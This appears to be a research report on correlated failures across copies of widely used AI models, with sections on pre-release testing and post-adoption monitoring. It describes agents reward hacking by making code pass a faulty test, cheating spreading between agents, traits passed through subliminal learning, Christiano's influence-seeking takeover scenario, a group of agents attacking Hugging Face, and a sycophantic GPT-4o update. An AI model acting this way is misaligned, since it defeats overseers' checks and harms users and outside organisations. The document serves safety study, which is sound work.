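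*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats sameness as the main failure in creative writing and brainstorming, where people want a range of options. Hatmi describes an experiment in which nine people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy all named it "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Any one of them might have been pleased with the name, but a company that had paid for nine ideas would be disappointed.

A company that develops only its best idea can be worse off with AI even if AI improves its average idea. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best of ten independent ideas is then, on average, 1.54 standard deviations better than the average idea. Now suppose AI raises average quality by 0.27 standard deviations, as Holzner and colleagues estimated, but also makes the quality of any two ideas correlate at 0.5. The best of ten is then, on average, only 1.36 standard deviations better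 than the average unaided idea. In this example, AI makes the best idea worse once the correlation exceeds about 0.32. Researchers cannot infer this correlation from text similarity, because similar-sounding product ideas can sell very differently.

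## Copies of one model that misbehave in the same way

A widely used model could have a flaw in its goals or habits, such as a tendency to cheat on hard tasks. Some researchers fear that many copies of it could then misbehave together, causing damage that society could not undo. Experiments support parts of this argument, but its most important steps are still conjecture.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

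The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a catastrophe that follows years of apparently successful adoption:

1. Developers train AI by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence.
2. Such systems make themselves useful, and companies, police forces and armies give them more work.
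3. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might take its investors' money and run, for example. People deal with these failures as they occur.
4. Dependence grows until society could not recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well.
5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. The disruption puts others in situations unlike their training, so they fail too, and frightened people make matters worse.

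Christiano uses the term "correlated automation failure" for AI systems failing together because they have similar incentives, face the same shock and disrupt one another. This can happen even if the systems don't share a base model. Copies of a single model would have another reason to fail together, since they would all start with the same flaw.

Recovery gets harder as dependence grows because fewer organisations are left to help. If a flaw disables every organisation that relies on a certain model, and 100 out of 1,000 rely on it, nine working organisations remain for each failed one, whereas if 900 rely on it, only one remains for every nine that failed. Christiano thinks people could withstand such a failure only if they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on the machines. The influence-seeking systems would still exist afterwards and might be too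 sophisticated to remove.

The scenario assumes that researchers have not solved "intent alignment", which means getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. It also assumes that AI systems come into wide use before they become dangerous. If progress were very fast, Christiano expected similar problems to arise inside a single AI company.

The most uncertain assumption is that training produces influence-seeking systems. Christiano found this very plausible but did not know how often it would happen. He reasoned that influence is useful for many goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might get one that roughly does the right thing before any system is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano also acknowledged that any precise picture of a catastrophe is unlikely to come true.

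### What copies share from the start

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the worry about correlated failures more directly to base models. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to run most AI agents, which would then share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. Each agent could do its own job as intended while contributing to a much larger harm. They suggest using more varied models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. They also note that new developers had begun to produce leading models more cheaply, which could reduce the reliance on a few models.

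Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of copies acting alike. When 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better by cooperating, the agents all switched to betrayal at the same time. In another test, agents sharing a computer system sent 2.4 million automated job requests in one run, and only 117 jobs were accepted.

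So many agents sent frequent requests that the system became almost useless, whereas one agent doing so would have been only a nuisance. Anthropic concluded that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others in the same situation will probably make it too. It expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and run on different models. Even identical copies do not always act alike, as the language models in the European Central Bank's simulated fund showed.

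### Cheating that spreads by contact

Reid and colleagues distinguish monoculture, in which copies of a model share its flaws even if they never interact, from conformity, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. If each of 256 isolated copies has a 7% chance of cheating, about 18 will cheat. When cheating spreads by contact, it starts with a few agents and then passes to others that see those agents' work.

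Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking spreads through contact between agents. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments, with design and analysis fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

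These results come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Catching a cheat therefore did not stop other agents from copying it. This may be partly because they could learn from it how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. But the label in the record also mattered, since agents copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted.

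Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and nothing marked its work as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All the agents ran the same model, so different weights cannot explain the gap. However, most of the cheating neighbours were not chosen at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

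The habit did not always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. The models' weights never changed, so the influence came mostly from what the agents could still read.

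Warnings also helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and two after two warnings. But a warning was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. *Mind Viruses* (2026) similarly reports that when agents persuaded one another to adopt new goals, the goals did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas.

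The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. About 80% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

A model can also start cheating after seeing code from a different model that cheats. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models code written by small models that had learned to cheat in training. GPT-5.5 copied the cheating less than 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 up to 85% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 at most 18% of the time. Code review reduced the cheating, though reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

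An agent's tendency to imitate others therefore depends partly on its model, and copies of one model share that tendency from the start. Suppose six agents see each cheater's work and each has a 30% chance of imitating it. Each cheater then leads to 1.8 more on average, and the cheating spreads. If half of the agents ran a model that never imitated cheats, each cheater would lead to only 0.9 more on average, and the cheating would die out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends mixing models and separating groups of agents for this reason. It also shows that agents on entirely different models can still share some risk if they react to one another.

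### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up habits from each other during training. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the data acquires the trait anyway. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher instructed to prefer owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the transfer worked when both models came from the same base model but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

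A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a shared base helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\delta$. On any given input, their outputs then differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\delta$:

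$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\,|J\delta|^2\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, even number sequences, tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. This does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. If the two models have very different weights, $\delta$ is not small and the argument fails.

A shared base makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained teachers to prefer an animal and then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. They counted a transfer when a student became more likely to name the animal than any student in a control group. The results for small Pythia models were:

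| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying traits can pass from teacher to student too. They made a teacher model cheat in a chess game that it could not win honestly, then trained students from the same base model on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been pushed towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which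 contain more information than ordinary text. The effect might therefore be weaker for a company that trains only on another model's written answers.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model, but Tang and colleagues also found it without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. In Tang's Pythia models, however, the numbers' frequencies alone preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

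A developer that trains a new version of a model on an older version's output could pass on an unwanted behavior that nobody can see in the data. The risk should be greatest when both versions come from the same base model, and smaller when the developer trains the new one from scratch. These experiments were designed to produce the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does in commercial training.

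### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack began when the agents cheated on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that about 700 agents eventually joined. Some recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment but continued because others were taking part and the original task seemed impossible.

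This resembles Vaid's findings, but it is hard to tell how much of the misbehaviour spread through contact between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that joined may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade. Running the same test without a message board would help show how many agents would have misbehaved anyway.

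The incident shows that many agents can misbehave together and affect an outside organisation. But these agents belonged to one developer and were taking the same test, so the incident is much weaker evidence about copies that work for different deployers on different tasks.

### Reasons to expect less correlation

Deployers give their copies different instructions, tools and permissions, which makes the copies less likely to misbehave in the same way. A copy that can only book hospital appointments cannot move money, whatever its tendencies. Small differences in instructions can also change behavior a lot. When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 6% when agents weren't told this. The protection is weaker when deployers use a model for the same job, such as writing software, with similar instructions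 and broad permissions.

Copies also share good behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of Claude agents cooperated 80–90% of the time over many generations. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often stayed below 60%. If everyone had used the most cooperative model, the whole population would have behaved better.

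Whether using several models is safer than using one depends partly on how much damage a single flawed model can do. Suppose each new model has an independent 5% chance of a dangerous flaw. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that every system has the flaw. With ten equally popular models, the chance that at least one is flawed is 40%, but the chance that all ten are is negligible. Variety therefore helps if the nine sound models can contain the flawed one, but it makes catastrophe more likely if a single flawed model is enough to cause it.

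A flaw shared by every copy may also be easier to find because it appears so often. If 1,000 deployers each run 100 tasks a day and the flaw appears once in 10,000 tasks, it appears ten times a day. A single deployer sees it only once every 100 days, but the developer could hear of hundreds of cases within a few months and fix the flaw for everyone.

This works only for flaws that appear in ordinary use. In Christiano's scenario, the systems behave well until a crisis changes their situation, so years of good results may be little reassurance. Christiano also warned that fixing small failures quickly could leave people without a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act.

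### From cheating on a test to catastrophe

Experiments now provide good evidence that copies of a model can act alike and that bad behavior can spread between agents, but there is less evidence from everyday use. In February 2026, before the investigations into the Hugging Face attack, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited.

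The biggest difference is that Vaid's agents broke a rule to complete the task they had been given, while Christiano's systems would have to seek influence across many tasks, probably for years. Cheating shows that training can leave models with habits their developers do not want, but it is weak evidence that those habits will grow into a lasting aim of gaining influence.

The scenario also requires safeguards to fail. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that multiple layers of protection help only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. Copies of a model are therefore poor checks on each other, and Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that their agreement on a wrong answer can look like confirmation. There is some evidence for this concern, since Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. But people, simple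 software rules and unrelated models can also check a model's outputs.

The most speculative step is that society could lose the ability to recover. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its older models kept working, and the overlapping outages of September ended within hours. In both cases, the affected models stopped working and people remained in control of the repairs. These cases are reassuring about how much organisations depend on AI today, but they are little evidence about a future in which AI also runs the police, the armed forces and the systems needed for the repairs.

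## What tests before release can and cannot show

Before releasing a base model, a developer can measure how often it fails, but not how many organisations will come to depend on it or what they will do when it fails. Developers could still learn more about shared failures before release than they can from a single failure rate.

### One test score, two outcomes

A pre-release evaluation estimates a failure rate, such as the share of test questions a model gets wrong. The total harm after release also depends on who adopts the model, what they use it for, what backups they have and how people react to its answers.

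Suppose a model checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. In tests it always misses one combination, which occurs in 0.1% of prescriptions, and catches all the others. Pharmacies in one region handle a million prescriptions a year, so about 1,000 contain the combination. Pharmacies that don't use the model catch it by other means, and doctors' own software also checks every prescription. The region could end up in either of these situations:

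| | Limited adoption | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of prescriptions that go through the model | 20% | 90% |
| Dangerous prescriptions that the model misses | 200 | 900 |
| Doctors' software | Uses another model and catches 90% of these | Uses the same model and catches none |
| Dangerous prescriptions that reach patients | 20 | 900 |

The test result is the same in both situations, but wide adoption does 45 times as much harm. Testing more prescriptions would estimate the 0.1% more precisely without showing which situation will occur. A prediction based only on the test result must be the same for both, so it will be wrong by at least 440 prescriptions in one of them.

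A developer can still make a conditional forecast, such as "if 90% of pharmacies adopt the model and doctors use it too, 900 dangerous prescriptions will get through". It can also use its earlier releases to guess how widely the model will be adopted, but no test of the model can confirm that guess, because adoption depends on customers.

Some risks depend on things that do not yet exist when a model is released. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a census of Hugging Face in which just four small base models had about 2,700 tagged derivatives, or models built from them. The developers could not have tested these derivatives before releasing the base models. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people also change their behaviour in response to an AI system and find new uses for it.

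*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants seem to make programmers' code more uniform in style, though not in its overall approach to a problem. It warns that widespread reliance on such assistants can create risks even if every suggestion looks harmless, in which case tests of individual suggestions would show no failures.

### What developers could check earlier

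Developers could examine at least three of the problems in the preceding cases before release. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, testing cannot anticipate every kind of failure. The report describes an "evaluation gap" between models' test results and their real-world behaviour.

Before release, the easiest of these risks to check is whether a new model makes the same mistakes as existing ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A law firm would therefore have got more correct answers from the best model than from a vote of all 15. Shared errors are probably not the only reason, since a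 vote counts the answers of weak and strong models equally. A developer could run the same comparison between its unreleased model and the models its customers already use. It would still have to decide how much agreement to expect if the models' errors were independent, and the result would go out of date as rivals released new models.

A developer can also fine-tune its own model for common jobs and test how well the resulting models resist attacks. *SafeGene* (2026) did this with five model families and four tasks, and the average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and found that safety scores could change even when only the random seed differed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models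 sometimes answer dangerous requests with incoherent text, which automated judges rate unreliably. A developer would therefore need to test several versions for each job and use more than one judge. Derivatives of earlier models are a good guide to what deployers are likely to build. Those in the Hugging Face census included coding and cybersecurity models, and some whose makers had deliberately stopped them from refusing requests.

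How people will react to a model and to each other is the hardest thing to examine before release. Developers can simulate a population of users, much as Kohli simulated investors, but *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that a simulated society can behave differently when it gets larger. Simulated people may also respond differently to the same fact depending on whether they read it as a percentage or as a story about a named person. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations can misrepresent the people they model, and so should not inform important decisions without clear limits on how researchers build, validate and use them.

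Simulations are more useful for finding out which unknown facts matter. Kohli's simulation showed that automatic selling rules could deepen a market fall more than similar advice did. It could not show how many investors will have such rules, but it gave regulators a reason to find out.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model that gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 tests may give some when people use it a billion times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from the small test.

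Instead of recording only whether each answer was dangerous, they estimate each query's elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour on any one attempt. A query that the model refused in the test might still work once in 10,000 attempts. They then convert this probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with the probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches, then for large $n$

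$$\psi(n)\approx c+d\ln n$$

This is a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. The line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

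| Number of queries | Approximate elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The worst of a million queries would therefore work about once in 18 attempts, even though the worst query in the test worked about once in 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 test queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

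Another of their experiments more closely resembled wide adoption. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in areas like sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. So a developer can estimate how badly a model might behave under the worst of many deployers' instructions, at least on artificial questions.

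### Why more uses are different from linked deployers

The method deals with the number of uses but not with dependence between deployers. To calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour, Jones and colleagues use

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The formula multiplies the chances that each query does no harm, which is correct if the answers are independent. But as the example of the 100 deployers showed, the same average failure rate can result from scattered failures or from all the deployers failing on the same day. The elicitation probabilities contain no information about which deployers share an update, receive the same attack on the same day or have a backup.

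The forecast also assumes that the test queries resemble those after release. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two sets differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that often works. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, but ten million real queries would include it about 100 times. A line fitted to ordinary queries would not account for the trick.

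Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors with real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose fine-tuning the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two small-scale experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

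A developer can make a test more realistic by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a newer model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the types that both the replay and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts cover, which are all kinds of forbidden content, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The replay's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It forecast 1.7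 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Some of these errors came from technical differences between the replay and the real service, which OpenAI can fix. Old conversations also reflect how people used the old model, which is a harder problem. The ChatGPT forecasts left out API and business traffic, so they covered little of what other companies build on OpenAI's models. Even a perfect replay ends with the model's reply, so it would not show whether a million other investors had received the same advice.

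### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch. The automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the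 model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test probably would not have helped. If people enjoy flattery, asking ten times as many whether they like the model just measures the same misleading preference more precisely. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test used the same kind of rating, so it was a poor check on a problem those ratings had helped cause.

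OpenAI's update is only a partial example of a risk that appears after wide adoption, because OpenAI could have found the problem before release but failed to look for it. A test can measure flattery in a single conversation, and OpenAI later said it was adding such tests to its release process. The main harm also came from one company's product, which the company could restore to the old version within days. A flaw that many deployers had built into their own products would have been harder to reverse.

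Wide use did matter, because the flaw reached a huge number of people almost at once and because people had changed what they used ChatGPT for. OpenAI said that a year earlier it had seen much less use for deeply personal advice, which was not a main focus at the time. Tests designed around the older uses would have given too little weight to the conversations in which flattery could do the most damage.

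### The cases compared

The table compares what tests could have shown in each case with what depended on real use.

| Case | What a test could have shown | What needed real use |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Whether different screening models reject the same sample applicants | Which employers adopt them, who applies where, and how many people every employer rejects |
| Different models' shared errors | How often a new model gives the same wrong answer as existing ones | Whether organisations rely on those models to check each other |
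| Invented software packages | Which false names recur across runs and models | Whether attackers register the names and programmers install the packages |
| Fable 5 | How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards | When a government would intervene, and how many products had no substitute |
| September outages | Whether one deployer's backup works on an ordinary day | How many users switch at once, and whether the backup can cope |
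| Finance | Whether models give the same advice on the same news | How much money follows the advice, and how many investors have automatic selling rules |
| Writing | How similar a model's answers to the same request are | How people edit the answers, and whether they start to avoid typical AI words |
| AI agents | Whether copies of a model imitate a cheating teammate | Which tasks, permissions and contacts deployers give them |
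| GPT-4o update | Whether the model flatters users | How people who rely on it for personal advice respond over time |

Outside researchers ran many of the tests in the middle column on models already in use, but these tests did not require a large number of users. Churilov's search for recurring package names, for example, would cost a developer very little to run.

A shared data centre, not a property of either model, probably linked the September outages of Claude and Grok. Examining suppliers might have revealed this link beforehand, but no model evaluation would have.

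Even a sound test of a hiring model can give false reassurance. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier study, funded by pymetrics, in which outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained them during training to avoid discriminatory gaps. Some positions still had such gaps among real applicants. Both findings can be true because a model can meet a standard on the data used to build it but not on the people who actually apply.

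### Staged release

Releasing a model in stages is a compromise between testing it in private and giving it to everyone. Anthropic gives a small group of customers access to a new model days before the public, according to its *Behind the model launch* (2026). After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In June 2026, at the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and the government approved customers one by one, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*.

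The government wanted to keep GPT-5.6's dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states, according to Fortune (2026). A limited release can do this without revealing much about shared failures. It also limits the damage from an early fault and leaves most organisations on other systems that could serve as backups. But a few days is too short for companies to abandon their old software or for users to change their habits. Volunteers and selected partners may also be more skilled and more alert to mistakes than later users.

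A longer trial would still miss effects that appear only when a large share of the market uses a product. Suppose a job has 50 applicants and five get callbacks, and a writing tool doubles an applicant's chance if no other applicant uses it. One user's chance rises from 10% to 20%. If all 50 use the tool, there are still only five callbacks, so each applicant's chance is 10% again. A trial with one user per job would find that the tool doubles the chance of a callback.

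Something like this may have happened on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from before and after the site introduced an AI tool that writes cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job descriptions more closely, and they seemed to get about 5% more callbacks, though that estimate is not robust. But across the market, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputations, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

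The tool wrote 16.8% of all letters after its launch. If it had written only 0.1%, employers would have had little reason to stop trusting well-matched letters, so a small trial would probably have found only the benefit to users. Some of the loss of trust may be due to GPT-4, which came out a month before the tool. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, so the evidence suggests that letters became a less useful signal to employers, not that the job market got worse overall.

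Small trials are also bad at detecting systemic rejection. Suppose 1% of employers try a new screening model, and 100,000 people each apply to ten employers at random. Only about 430 people would apply to two or more of those employers, and about 11 to three or more. If half of all employers used the model, almost 99,000 people would apply to two or more employers that used it.

Economists have a better design for this problem. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French programme that helped educated young people find work. The study randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who in each market got the offer. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they seem to have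 come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. Comparing only helped and unhelped people within one town would have made the programme look better than it was.

A developer could borrow this design by offering a new model to most employers in some towns and to few or none in others, instead of to 1% of employers everywhere. Someone would have to combine the employers' records to count the people whom every local employer rejected, but they could do so while most of the country still used other systems. The design suits local services such as recruitment or medical appointments much better than finance, because investors in different towns trade the same shares and a sell-off that began in one town would lower prices for all of them.

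## How shared failures could be detected after adoption

Evidence of a shared failure usually exists once a model is in wide use, but it is scattered among many organisations. Post-adoption monitoring means collecting and comparing data on how a model behaves across its deployers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of data to collect: which products include the model, how people use each product, and what harm results. Developers have much of the data on products, deployers have much of the data on use, and the data on harm is spread among courts, hospitals, newspapers and the people affected.

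| Method | Data needed | Who holds them | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of conversations | Conversations with a hosted model | The developer | Faults and misuse that recur in many conversations | One person's results at several deployers, and much business use |
| Linked personal records | Decisions about the same person at many deployers | Deployers, or a vendor that serves many of them | Systemic rejection | Harms that involve no decision about an individual |
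| Common test questions | Products' answers to identical questions | Anyone who can use the products | Shared errors, jailbreaks and sudden changes | Internal tools, and problems the questions don't cover |
| Incident databases | News stories and submitted reports | Public databases | Visible harms, such as accidents and lawsuits | Slow harms, and harms nobody connects with AI |
| Dependency maps | Each product's model, version and suppliers | Deployers, developers and cloud companies, each in part | Which products a fault or outage could reach | Errors that unrelated models share |

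### Eight failures in one week

Suppose a regulator gets weekly reports from 50 deployers, each of which has a serious failure in 2% of weeks. It should expect one failure a week. If the failures are independent, the chance of eight or more is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{50-k}$$

This is about 1 in 150,000, so such a week should occur about once in 3,000 years. A regulator that saw eight failures could be confident that something had linked them, but a shared model is only one possible link.

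The deployers may all have received the same hard input. Suppose that in one week out of 20, something like a new tax form confuses every kind of model, and each deployer has a 20% chance of failing. In other weeks the chance is about 1%. The average failure rate is still 2%, but weeks with eight or more failures now occur about twice a year, even if all 50 deployers use unrelated models.

A change in reporting can produce the same signal. For example, each deployer might fail in 16% of weeks but report only one failure in eight. If a newspaper story about AI errors prompts them all to report every failure for a week, the expected count rises from one to eight, even though the products fail no more often than before.

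The regulator can test these explanations by comparing deployers of different models. Suppose 25 of the 50 use one base model, the rest use others, and all eight failures occur in the first group. If the cause were a tax form or a newspaper story that affected all 50 equally, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500. But the regulator can make this comparison only if it knows which model each deployer uses. It also needs the date of each failure, because failures that happened at different times can be reported together.

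Waiting for eight failures means missing smaller faults, but an alarm set at four would go off by chance about once a year for these 50 deployers. If the regulator watched 1,000 such groups, it would get about 18 false alarms a week. With the alarm set at eight, it would get one every three years.

### What developers can learn from conversations

A developer that hosts its model could look for shared faults in its users' conversations, but there are too many for people to read, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's tool for this:

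1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

Clio shows analysts only groups of conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. For safety investigations, Anthropic omits some of Clio's privacy steps so that a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

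Clio has revealed patterns that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, but Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. This was shared misuse, not a shared model failure. The closest Clio came to finding a shared failure was in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which wrongly flagged whole groups of harmless conversations, including requests for help with CVs and questions about Dungeons & Dragons.

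The published Clio analysis excluded all business customers, including everyone who used Claude through the API. Safety investigations cover some API traffic, but not traffic from certain trusted organisations whose agreements rule out data retention. Anthropic therefore learns least from Clio about products that other companies build, where many shared failures would occur.

Even with full coverage, Clio would be a poor way to find systemic rejection. If 20 employers used Claude to screen CVs, removing applicants' names would also remove the evidence that all 20 had rejected the same person. Clio also doesn't cover what people do after a conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare events. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations.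 That would be about five conversations, too few to establish much of a pattern.

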